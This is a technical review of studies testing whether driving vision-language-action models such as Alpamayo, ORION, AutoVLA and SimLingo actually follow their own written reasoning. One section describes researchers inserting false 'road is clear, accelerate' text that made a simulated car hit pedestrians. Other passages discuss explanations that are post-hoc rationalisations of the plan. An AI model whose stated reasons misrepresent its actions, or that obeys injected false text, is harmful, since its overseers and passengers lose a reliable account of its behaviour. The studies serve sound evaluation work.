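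The model's own mistakes can also affect its driving. On the suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 kept stopping while its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced these texts with the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The new text removed the invented obstacles and added a command, so the experiment does not show which change got the car moving again.

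Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right direction, but less strongly. The invented car shortened the model's path by 0.066 metres, about a sixth of the effect in Alpamayo-1.5. The instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.051 metres, which is closer to the result for Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the stronger link between text and plan in Alpamayo-1.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

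### A false "road is clear" and a real obstacle

Failing to stop is usually more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily on an empty road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text stating that the road was clear and that Alpamayo-1.5 should accelerate. With its own text, the model always stopped.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
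|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the road | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override visual information about an obstacle that is hard to see, but not about one that dominates the image. The difference in results between pedestrians and the stopped car supports this. The difference between the two pedestrian positions depends on a single trial, so it is weak evidence on whether position matters. Cars and pedestrians also differ in ways other than visibility, and the researchers point out that size, distance and contrast could each affect the result.

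The experimenters wrote the false text, but Alpamayo-1.5's own text also left out a pedestrian in the car's lane about a quarter of the time when the pedestrian was 10 to 20 metres away. An omission is less misleading than stating that the road is clear, so this rate does not estimate how often the model would crash.

### Faithfulness and robustness

Nguyen and colleagues argue from these results that designers face a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. The text can reliably explain the driving only if the trajectory follows it, but then a false sentence does more harm and can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues place Alpamayo-1.5 on the faithful side and ORION on the robust side.

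ORION is a poor example of robustness. The meaning of a false sentence doesn't affect its plan, but the choice and number of words can still change its speed considerably. An instruction to stop for a pedestrian raised its average speed by more than a quarter, and repeating "depicts" 150 times in each answer cut its speed almost in half. The text is therefore not a useful explanation of the plan, yet bad text can still change how the car drives. A planner that never received the text would avoid this second problem.

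The trade-off also depends on where the mistake arises. If the model's visual features include a pedestrian but its text omits her, a planner that relies on the images may still brake. Ignoring the text does not help if the visual features miss her too.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the trajectory decoder, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical actions. A detector would let the trajectory keep following text that passes the check, though the detector's mistakes could then affect the trajectory. A limit would reduce faithfulness more directly. In the trials with the stopped car, the model avoided a crash by relying on the images over the text, so the text did not explain why the car stopped.

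### Five edits on real recordings

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and both Alpamayo models on recordings of real traffic. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, and repeated the tests with three random seeds. They made five kinds of edit:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- *Swap* inserts a decision from another scene, such as accelerating to keep up with a vehicle instead of slowing for speed bumps.
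- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, for example turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.
- *Negate* uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

The swap, mistake and negate edits change what the text means. The delete and filler edits test whether the model needs only some text, or some number of tokens, in that position.

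For comparison, the researchers also blanked each model's camera images and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the average change in metres. For the five text edits, the researchers subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
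| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5 is 0.639 metres, and blanking its cameras moves the trajectory by 3.28 metres. The rewritten decision therefore has

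0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 19.5%

of the effect of losing the images. Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even the strongest edit reaches only about a fifth of the camera response. But they also call this model consistently sensitive to content, because all three changes of meaning had substantial effects.

AutoVLA's and ORION's plans changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it gave a different decision. For AutoVLA, this may be partly because the edits that changed the meaning altered only the reason for the action, so the rest of the chain-of-thought could still support the original plan. Even so, rewriting the decision moved AutoVLA's trajectory by about 10% of the camera response on PhysicalAI-AV, which suggests that the model uses some of the text's content.

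Alpamayo-R1's results are harder to interpret. Rewriting the stated decision moved the model's trajectory by 0.483 metres, but negating it or swapping in another had much smaller effects. If the model consistently followed the stated decision, all three edits should have had a substantial effect. The model may instead have responded to particular wording, or the edits may have required manoeuvres of different sizes.

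Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its plan barely more than paraphrasing the text did. So a false text can change the plan even though the model would have made much the same plan with no text. In ordinary traffic, the images and motion history apparently provide enough information for the plan, and the model's own text mostly repeats it. Tests that insert contradictory sentences therefore make it easy to overestimate the text's influence.

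### Why the verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5 differ

The 20.1 metres in the simulator and the 0.639 metres on real recordings measure different things. The first is the distance a car lost while the same false text was in place for 5.9 seconds, and the second is the average change in a single plan.

The results can be roughly compared by how much steady extra braking would produce each one. Extra braking at a constant rate a shifts the car's position by ½at² after t seconds, and by an average of aT²/6 over a plan lasting T seconds. For Alpamayo, T is 6.4 seconds.

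| Test of Alpamayo-1.5 | Measured change | Equivalent steady braking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented car, single plan | 0.391 m after 2 s | 0.20 m/s² |
| Rewritten decision, single plan | 0.639 m on average over 6.4 s | 0.09 m/s² |
| Invented car, throughout a drive | 20.1 m after 5.9 s | 1.15 m/s² |

For single plans, the effects in the two studies differ by about a factor of two. This compares only their size, since the edits to real recordings also changed steering and sometimes called for more speed. But it indicates that most of the apparent gap comes from the effect building up over successive plans. In closed-loop driving, each new plan starts from a car that has already slowed down, and its motion history may lead the model to keep slowing. This probably explains why the equivalent braking is almost six times as strong in closed-loop driving as in a single plan.

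The remaining factor of two could easily come from the scenes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar simulator made Alpamayo rely less on the images and more on the text, and they describe their effect sizes as an upper bound. The simulated roads were also empty, whereas in a real recording, a text that calls for acceleration may conflict with a red light or the brake lights of a car ahead.

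The replacement texts also differed. Nguyen and colleagues asked for a complete stop, while some of Manalu and colleagues' edits only reversed the direction of a nudge. Even a model that followed the text exactly would barely change its trajectory in response to a reversed nudge. If "nudge left" and "nudge right" each mean half a metre, the two paths are never more than about a metre apart. The average gap over the whole plan might be half a metre, or about 15% of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

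A complete stop changes the trajectory much more. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its trajectory will differ from constant speed by an average of about 13.5 metres over 6.4 seconds. An effect of 0.639 metres would be less than 5% of the change expected from full compliance. The average reported by Manalu and colleagues combines edits to speed and direction, so the plans could follow small nudges closely but respond only weakly to instructions to stop.

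The simulator result looks weaker by the same standard. Braking at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds would shorten the path by 4 metres, about ten times the 0.391 metres that Nguyen and colleagues measured in single plans. Some steps in their test may have started at low speed, leaving less distance to lose, but the average plan was still far from a firm stop.

They also base the word "strongly" partly on Cohen's d, a standardised effect size that divides the average change by its variation, so a small but consistent change can score highly. Alpamayo-R1's path became less than 7 centimetres shorter in response to the invented car, yet Cohen's d, calculated from the averages of separate runs, was about −1.1. This is good evidence that the text has an effect, but not that the effect is large enough to control the car.

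The two sets of results are compatible. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, usually by adjusting a plan it could have made without the text. The effect can become dangerous if the same false text persists for several seconds and the images only weakly contradict it.

### Is camera blanking a fair yardstick?

Comparing text edits with blanked cameras is useful because it puts the changes within each model on one scale. For instance, none of the five text edits changes the plan nearly as much as removing all visual information does. But the comparison does not fairly measure how much of a driving decision comes from the text.

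Blanking the cameras hides the lanes, the bend in the road, the traffic lights and all other road users from the model. A text edit usually changes one decision, so it could alter the plan much less than blanking the cameras does, even if the text fully determined whether the car slowed.

Blank images are also unlike normal driving, and the model's response to them may be arbitrary. If it stops, its plan could change by many metres on a fast road and by almost nothing in a queue. A model that mostly continues its recent motion would barely respond to blank images, so the same text effect would look larger as a percentage. The percentage could also easily exceed 100% if a model obeyed a false instruction to stop, so it is not a share of a whole.

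A better denominator would be the change that the new text calls for. For each edit, a researcher could calculate the smallest change in speed or lane position that would count as following the new decision, then report how much of that change the model made. A value near 100% would mean that the model followed the new text, whether it called for a nudge or a stop. The score would need a sign, so that accelerating after the word "stop" would count as negative.

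### A test that found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* found no influence of the text in Alpamayo-1.5, but it based that finding on one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers inserted five contradictory texts, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The plotted trajectories stayed close together.

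Some of these findings could be compatible with the other results. The researchers judged the trajectories by eye, and a shift of 0.4 metres is hard to see on a path tens of metres long. They also found that removing the text made no visible difference while the images and motion history were available. Manalu and colleagues found much the same when they deleted the text.

Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories still did not spread when *CausalDriveBench* hid both the images and the motion history. This is harder to reconcile with the other studies, because the text was then the only information about the scene. OpenREAD, another driving VLA in the same test, did begin to follow the texts once its images were hidden. Alpamayo-1.5 may fall back on a default plan when most of its input is missing, or the new text may never have reached its decoder. *CausalDriveBench* reports no check that would distinguish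 these explanations, so its result for a single scene is weak evidence against the effects the two larger studies found.

### Following the manoeuvre without using the reason

Even the positive results for Alpamayo-1.5 leave open whether the decoder used the reason in the sentence or only the word "stop".

The texts about the invented pedestrian and the invented car give the same manoeuvre but different reasons for it. In single plans on the suburban road, their effects were almost identical, at 0.334 and 0.328 metres. This doesn't settle whether the model uses the reason, because a pedestrian and a car blocking the lane are equally good reasons to stop, and a model that used the reason might respond to both in the same way.

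A more informative test would keep the word "stop" and change only the reason. The text could place the obstacle 10 metres ahead in one version and 50 metres in another, or cite something irrelevant such as the colour of a parked car. A model that used the reason would brake harder for the nearer obstacle and might ignore the parked car. A model that treated the sentence as a command to stop would respond the same way to all three, and its explanation would be accurate about the manoeuvre but not about why the car was stopping.

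## Does changing the scene change both the text and the plan?

When a model brakes and its text mentions a pedestrian, a scene intervention can test whether the pedestrian affected the braking, for example by erasing her from the camera images and running the model again. Replacing the model's text can't show this.

### Four possible outcomes

Mayumu and colleagues sort the results of such tests by which outputs change:

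| | Trajectory changes | Trajectory stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text changes | Both change | Text-only change |
| Text stays the same | Silent failure | Neither changes |

They call the outcome "faithful" when both the text and the plan change, and "robust" when neither does. These labels can mislead because the right outcome depends on what the researcher changed.

Suppose a car slows at a zebra crossing and produces the text "slow down for the pedestrian". If the pedestrian caused the slowing, erasing her from the scene should change both the text and the plan. Similarly, Foutter and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree and should continue straight once the tree is gone. Erasing a car parked in a side street should change neither the text nor the plan. A model trained to describe everything in view could reasonably change its text in that case, but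 the labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* exclude such details.

A text-only change can also be correct. If the crossing has both a pedestrian and a red light, the car should still stop when the pedestrian is removed, but the text should then cite the light. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allows for this when it tests general vision-language models by editing out the features that an explanation cites. If the model's answer stays the same, a judge checks whether the explanation has shifted to valid features that remain.

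Some silent failures are harmless. If the pedestrian is ten metres further away, the car can brake more gently and "slow down for the pedestrian" is still accurate. A silent failure is dangerous when the car no longer slows but the text still describes it as slowing.

When neither output changes, the model may have recognised the scene correctly both times, or its outputs may not depend much on the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes a model that answered "Going ahead" under every type of image corruption, whatever the cameras showed.

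### Erasing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues erased the objects that driving VLAs gave as reasons for their manoeuvres. From each text, they extracted the phrase naming the key object, such as "the stopped truck", and checked that it referred to a single physical object that an editor could remove. One program located the object in the first frame where it was visible, another outlined it, and a third tracked the outline through the remaining frames. The researchers did this for every camera view that showed the object, then reviewed and corrected the outlines by hand.

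The researchers chose the editing software by having five annotators rate sample edits from three programs on how realistic the image looked, whether the object and its visual traces were gone, and whether the rest of the scene was intact. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. It can also erase shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline, which matters because the model could still infer a car from the red glow of its tail lights on the road. The researchers discarded scenes where such traces survived or the edit left conspicuous damage.

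The edited images covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. All the scenes came from PhysicalAI-AV because most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that a model's text would give as the reason for its manoeuvre.

Manalu and colleagues inspected the new texts and found that none still treated the erased object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects in the text depend on the images, because a model that just repeated common phrases would sometimes have described the erased object as still there.

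However, the new trajectory did not always follow the manoeuvre in the new text. When a stopped truck was erased in the earlier example, the text switched from a right nudge to a left one, but the trajectory barely moved. The new text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason.

The researchers base this finding on their inspection and on examples, and they don't report how often such mismatches occur. The finding also doesn't show that editing the scene causes them, since Yu and colleagues found mismatches in 26 of 100 reliable texts from the same model without any editing.

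If the plan barely changes when the truck is removed, the original text may have been wrong to give the truck as the reason for the path. It would be useful to report the share of named objects whose removal changes the trajectory. A low share would suggest that the models often name objects that are in the scene but have little effect on the plan.

Even that share would need careful interpretation, because Manalu and colleagues kept the car's recorded motion history. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the erased vehicle, the history still showed the car slowing, and a model that continued the car's recent motion would keep slowing with the vehicle gone.

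### Erasing objects that should not matter

A test of causes also needs to remove objects that should have no effect on the trajectory. Without this comparison, a researcher can't tell whether the trajectory changed because the truck was gone or because the edit altered a large part of the image.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a way to choose such objects for planners that produce no text. The method deletes only objects that are stationary and clearly to the side of the car's path. It leaves borderline objects in place so that a planner never loses points for responding to something that could matter.

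The same paper reports a flaw in an earlier version of its test, which chose irrelevant objects using the same relevance score as the planner's filter. A filter that removed every low-scoring object got a perfect score on every planner, because the test deleted objects that the filter had already removed.

An object that a driving VLA's text doesn't mention may still be the real cause of the manoeuvre. If the text says the car is braking for a pedestrian, but erasing the pedestrian from the scene makes no difference and the car no longer brakes when an unmentioned cyclist is erased, the text gave the wrong reason.

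*SparseWAM* (2026) uses a wider range of edits. It removes the vehicle ahead in some images, adds a pedestrian to an open road in others, and converts daytime scenes to night or heavy rain, with 400 pairs of images for each type of edit. Two annotators check that the edit is complete and realistic, and that the road, other road users and camera viewpoint are unchanged. The night and rain images could show whether a driving VLA's stated reasons stay the same when the scene's appearance changes. But a careful driver may slow down in heavy rain, so a change in the trajectory would not always be an error.

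### Noise, darkness and fog

Ordinary disturbances affect the whole image rather than a single object. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes from PhysicalAI-AV. They ran each scene once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and dense fog. They applied each disturbance to all camera views, left the motion history unchanged, and reset the random seed before every run.

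This produced 15,968 comparisons between a clean run and a disturbed one. The text counted as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 5,443 cases (34%). The clean and disturbed trajectories differed by a mean of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it did not.

These figures are much larger than the typical distance between the two plans. The measure takes the distance d between the plans at each of 64 points and combines them as

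D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Two plans that are one metre apart at every point therefore have a deviation of 8 metres. Dividing the reported figures by 8 gives typical separations of about 2.7 metres and 0.5 metres. The accuracy results confirm that the undivided figures cannot be ordinary distances. D averages about 10 metres across all comparisons, but the clean and disturbed plans each averaged only about 2 metres from the human driver's path, so they could not typically have been 10 metres apart.

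Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe, and say that deviations of this size are enough to cross several lanes at motorway speeds. On their measure, however, 5 metres corresponds to a typical separation of about 0.6 metres, far less than the width of a lane. The threshold is reasonable for detecting that a plan has changed, but not for judging whether it is dangerous.

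They also tested changed text as a warning of a changed plan. Their published rates of correct, missed and false alarms are enough to calculate all four outcomes at the 5-metre threshold:

| Disturbance | Both change | Text only | Silent failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 14.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 77.9% |
| Strongest noise | 44.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| All eight disturbances | 28.4% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 50.4% |

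Silent failures rose from 4% of scenes under the weakest noise to about 26% under the strongest. The text was therefore least useful as a warning when the plans were least stable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, without testing it, that the model falls back on familiar phrases when its images are poor, while the trajectory decoder has no such fallback.

Neither the text nor the trajectory should change much under mild disturbances such as noise, which don't remove anything from the road. In one example, the text without noise is an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With noise, it becomes "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention," even though the vehicle is still there. If the trajectory also failed to account for the vehicle, the new text might have faithfully described a serious perception error, much like the text about the figure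 on the poster.

A passenger could not have detected that error from the text, which was worded as confidently for degraded images as for clean ones. On the road, there is also no clean copy of the scene for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore suggest comparing texts from consecutive moments, but have not yet tested this.

### Why prediction does not show causation

The trajectory was more likely to change when the text changed. It deviated by more than 5 metres in 83% of those cases, compared with about 23% of cases where the text stayed the same.

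This association could exist even if the text never reached the trajectory decoder, because the disturbance is a common cause of changes in both the text and the plan. If fog hides the vehicle ahead, the text may omit it and the decoder may separately produce a trajectory that no longer follows it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that shared features could explain the association.

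They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how often each disturbance changed the text and how far it moved the trajectory. This doesn't prove that the two are linked, because stronger noise would increase both even if they responded separately. Within a single disturbance, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.64, so noise strength doesn't fully explain the relationship. But some scenes are more ambiguous than others, which could make both outputs unstable. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a follow-up study of the same data, found that the text never changed in 26.5% of scenes and changed under all eight disturbances in 2.5%.

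In the follow-up, among cases where the text changed, the amount of rewording was almost uncorrelated with the size of the deviation (−0.027). This is only weak evidence against a causal link, because a single changed word can reverse the stated manoeuvre.

About 71% of the changed texts kept the same type of action, and 83% of the changed texts came with a plan deviation above 5 metres. So in at least half of the cases with changed text, the plan moved more than 5 metres although the stated type of action was the same. A new action word cannot explain those deviations. Either the decoder responded to other parts of the text, such as the reason, or the disturbed images affected it directly.

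To separate these explanations, a researcher could run the model on foggy images with the text from the clean run, and on clean images with the text from the foggy run. The trajectory should match the run that supplied the text if the text carries the effect of the fog, or the run that supplied the images if the images have a direct effect.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran a simpler experiment, limiting the model to a single token of text. The average displacement error, measured against the human driver's path, rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Generating text therefore seems to help this model plan, though the researchers note that limiting tokens may have effects besides removing the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that fog changes the trajectory by changing the text.

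### Blur and random variation

Mayumu and colleagues also tested Alpamayo-R1, so we can't tell from their results whether the pattern extends to other developers' models. They blurred the front-camera images and covered 10% of the area with a rectangle. Of 265 valid outputs, both the text and the trajectory changed in 221 (83.4%), only the trajectory changed in 38 (14.3%), only the text changed in 5, and neither changed in 1.

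Their own undisturbed runs cast doubt on the "faithful" label for the 221 cases. Across the three runs of each scene, which differed only in the random seed, the text varied in 88 of the 100 scenes. In each of those 88, either one text differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs differed, or all three texts were different. Across all 100 scenes, the share of pairs with different texts must therefore be between

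0.88 × 2/3 ≈ 59% and 88%

With blur and occlusion, the text changed in 226 of 265 cases (85%), which is within the range expected from changing the seed alone. The paper does not state whether each disturbed run used the same seed as its undisturbed counterpart. If the seeds differed, random variation could explain every change in the text.

The trajectories also varied at random. Mayumu and colleagues generated two trajectories for each disturbed scene and reported an average spread of 0.978 metres. Depending on how they calculated it, the two plans were about 1.4 to 2 metres apart on average, even though the images were identical. They don't say how far a trajectory had to move to count as changed, so the 97.7% that changed may reflect a very low threshold.

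This affects the silent-failure rate too. Because nearly every trajectory counted as changed, almost every unchanged text became a silent failure. If changes in the text and trajectory were unrelated, the expected number of silent failures would be

265 × (259/265) × (39/265) ≈ 38

which is the number they found. With only six unchanged trajectories, the test could hardly have detected a relationship. The similar rate in *Lost in Fog* (15.5%) is therefore not an independent confirmation, especially as that study used a definite threshold.

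### A control for random variation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed before each run, which is better than comparing runs with different seeds. They conclude that random variation did not contribute to their results, but a fixed seed may not remove all of it. The model selects each word by combining a random number with the probabilities of the possible words. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the images can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the sentence may then change. Even their weakest noise, which simulates the noise of an ordinary camera sensor, changed 18% of the texts.

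The remedy is to compare many runs of each version of the scene. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) makes the relevant distinction for driving models that answer questions. Rewording the question may shift the distribution of answers, but answers can also differ between runs because the model is close to guessing. The paper measures the shift with total variation distance, which also works for changes to a scene. If P(r) and Q(r) are the probabilities of text r before and after the change, the distance is

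TV = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

It is zero when the probabilities are identical and one when the two versions have no texts in common.

Suppose a model writes "slow down" in half its runs on a scene with a pedestrian and "keep speed" in the other half. A researcher then erases the pedestrian. The table compares a model that ignores the edit with one that responds to it.

| Text after the edit | Chance that one run before and one run after differ | Total variation distance |
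|---|---|---|
| Still half "slow down", half "keep speed" | 50% | 0 |
| Always "keep speed" | 50% | 0.5 |

If the runs use independent seeds, comparing one run before the edit with one run after it gives the same rate of change for both models, so repeated runs are needed to tell which model responded to the missing pedestrian.

A practical version of the test might run the model on each scene 20 times before the edit and 20 times after. The researcher would group the texts by manoeuvre and stated reason, so that a paraphrase would not count as a change. Small samples can differ by chance, so the researcher would also split 40 unedited runs into two groups of 20 and measure the distance between them. To count as a change, the distance between the runs before and after the edit would need to be clearly larger. The same comparison works for trajectories, using the average distance between plans.

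An object-removal test would need one more set of runs as a control, in which the same software erases a similar-sized patch of empty road or an object that can't affect the drive. If the text and trajectory change when the pedestrian is erased but not in the control runs, the random seed and the editing software are both unlikely explanations. The researcher could then classify the scene under one of the four outcomes with some confidence.

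## Can training tie the explanation to the action?

Most driving VLAs learn from examples in which a reason comes before a path. Developers often assume that a model trained this way will base its path on its reason. Some researchers have tested the assumption by leaving the reasoning out of the training data. Others have changed the training so that the path has to follow the text.

### Models trained without reasoning, images or motion data

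Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained the same driving model several times, withholding different information each time. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real drives. Each scene has camera images and text giving the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal. The model learns to output a chain-of-thought and then the expert driver's path. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning labels after receiving the expert's path, so they may be affected by hindsight, a risk that Huang and colleagues measured.

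The table gives nuPlan scores out of 100 for three-second plans. In the closed-loop test, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

| Information used in training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text input, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, text input | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text input only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasoning, text input without motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
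| Images, reasoning, no text input | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no difference, and neither did leaving out both the reasoning and the images. Song and colleagues propose that the plan comes mainly from the text input, and that the reasoning is a by-product of training.

The test also can't show much about the effect of reasoning, because the model without images scored 92.92, which left almost no room for improvement. In most traffic, a car's speed and recent path are enough to predict its path for the next three seconds. A more informative comparison would withhold the text input from two models and train only one of them to reason, but every model in this study without the text input had learned to reason.

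Missing speed information also partly explains the low scores without the text input. A planner needs the car's speed to place points in metres, and most of the drop in open-loop performance appeared when Song and colleagues removed the current state as well as the history.

They then applied RL post-training with 1,000 more scenes. The model that had already learned to reason did not improve (92.25 open-loop, 91.74 closed-loop). However, the rewards covered only the accuracy of the planned positions and speeds and the format of the output, not the content of the reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what rewarding that content could do.

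### A false motion history

Song and colleagues also tested finished models by making small changes to the text input. In one test, they added a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, this would carry a car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The end of the plan moved by an average of 8.71 metres in their RL-trained reasoning model and 7.58 metres in OmniDrive, whose developers had tried to make it less dependent on this kind of input.

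In the other test, the researchers mirrored the car's recent path, so that if it had come from the left, it appeared to have come from the right. Both models reversed the direction of their plans in every case. In the reasoning model's outputs, the researchers often found correct reasoning for a left turn alongside a planned path that went right.

Song and colleagues also measured how much attention the model gave each source while generating its path. In the final layer, the text input received 27.0% of the attention, the model's own reasoning 19.4% and the images 1.8%. They conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected", but 19.4% is a large share if the reasoning plays almost no role. In the shallow and middle layers, the reasoning received more attention than the text input. Attention to a source doesn't show that the model used it, so these figures don't settle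 whether the reasoning affects the path.

### What separately trained models leave open

Manalu and colleagues object to comparing separately trained models, and their objection applies to the table. One model may learn to brake when its text mentions a pedestrian, while another, trained without text, learns to brake directly from the images. Both get the same score, but deleting the first model's text would stop it from braking.

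The mirrored history is better evidence on this point because the researchers kept the model fixed and changed one input. In the contradictory cases, the false history outweighed whatever influence the text had. This doesn't show that the text had no influence, because the researchers didn't change it.

### Why imitation allows a planner to ignore its text

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, give a short proof that imitation does not require a planner to use a stated decision. Write x for the scene, c(x) for the decision recorded with it and a(x) for the expert's path. Training a planner P by imitation minimises the average error

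J(P) = E[ ℓ( P(x, c(x)), a(x) ) ]

where ℓ measures the difference between the two paths. Now take any planner P and build another one, P′, which ignores the decision it receives and works out the recorded one from the scene:

P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x))

On the training data, P′ produces the same paths as P, so its error is the same. The loss also doesn't measure what either planner would do with a different decision, such as "keep speed" in a scene where the expert stopped.

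The proof covers what training permits, which may differ from what a real network will learn. But if developers want the path to follow the text reliably, they need to add something that penalizes the model for ignoring the text.

### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 paper adds rewards that depend on the model's written reasoning. For one reward, a judge model compares the reasoning with a reference text and gives up to 5 points for describing the right behaviour with the right causes (Foutter and colleagues reproduce the judge's instructions). Another reward is for agreement between the reasoning and the trajectory.

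NVIDIA reports a 37% gain in consistency, which measures agreement between the text and the trajectory. A model can earn the consistency reward by changing its trajectory to fit the text or by changing its text to fit the trajectory. Intervening on the text could distinguish the two. Such interventions have stronger effects in Alpamayo-1.5 than in the released R1, but the difference may not be due to RL.

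Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after RL. Both checkpoints received the same inputs, with no navigation instruction. An annotator read the two explanations for each scene and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

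If RL improved the driving by improving the reasoning, the gains should be concentrated in scenes where the reasoning got better. Gains in sideways accuracy were most reliable in those scenes. But the later checkpoint also tended to steer more accurately where both checkpoints wrote similar text that didn't fit the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier checkpoint's text. When the two texts were similar, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene.

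This pattern suggests that RL improved the trajectories at least partly in a way that doesn't depend on the text. But it is only an association, and with 200 scenes split among six categories, some categories have few examples.

### Training on instructed alternatives

SimLingo, a driving VLA from 2025, addresses the gap in the imitation loss by training on more than one future for the same scene. Its developers simulated alternative paths and paired them with instructions. A scene in which the expert kept driving can therefore also appear with an instruction to stop and a path on which the car stops, and a planner that ignored the instruction could not fit both examples.

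Zhang and colleagues tested the released SimLingo model on frames from its own simulated drives. SimLingo also writes a commentary that states what it is doing, so they could present the same manoeuvre either as an instruction or as part of the model's own commentary:

| Manoeuvre | Plan follows it in the commentary | Plan follows it as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 29% | 99.6% |
| Slow down | 13% | 94.1% |
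| Keep speed | 20% | – |
| Speed up | 67% | 99.9% |

The middle column averages 32%. A plan that did not depend on the commentary would still fall into one of the four classes, so its four rates would add up to 100% and average 25%. By this measure, the commentary has little influence on the plan.

The commentary does have some effect on the plan. Plans ended 3.1 metres per second faster with commentary about accelerating than with commentary about slowing down. Removing the commentary changed the class of the plan in 13.9% of frames, while just rerunning the model with its usual randomness changed it in 7.3%.

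SimLingo therefore learned to follow instructions from outside the model, but not its own commentary. The alternative futures used in training were paired with those instructions, and nothing in them linked the model's commentary to its path.

### Revising the text or generating everything together

In CF-VLA (Counterfactual VLA), the model outputs a manoeuvre, predicts what would happen if it carried that manoeuvre out, and revises it if necessary. For example, it might change "keep speed" to "slow down" as a pedestrian approaches the kerb.

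Revising the stated manoeuvre could make it safer and better grounded, but strengthens its link to the trajectory only if the planner follows the revised version. A researcher can test whether it does by restoring the original manoeuvre after the model has revised it and checking whether the trajectory changes back.

*dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) changes the order of generation. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so its reasoning can't take account of a path it hasn't yet generated. dVLM-AD starts with a template with fixed headings and masked answers. It fills in the scene description, the manoeuvre and the path over several rounds, and every position can draw on every other.

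The manoeuvre the model stated depended partly on the number of blanks in the template. If the template reserved three blanks, the model tended to choose a phrase that filled them, such as "right lane change" when the correct answer was "keep lane". Ma and colleagues solved this problem by adding a special token that lets the model delete the blanks it doesn't need.

They report 9% better agreement between stated behaviour and trajectory than comparable left-to-right models. But joint generation makes agreement harder to interpret, because the stated manoeuvre can now adapt to the path as easily as the reverse. A model that fixed its path in an early round and then filled in a suitable reason would score well, even though its text would be a post-hoc rationalisation.

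Ma and colleagues also changed the model's instructions, for example by asking for a trajectory without any reasoning, which tests whether the model keeps to its template. A researcher could also use the template to test whether the stated manoeuvre influences the rest of the output, by fixing the manoeuvre as "turn right" and letting the model fill in everything else.

### Decisions as commitments

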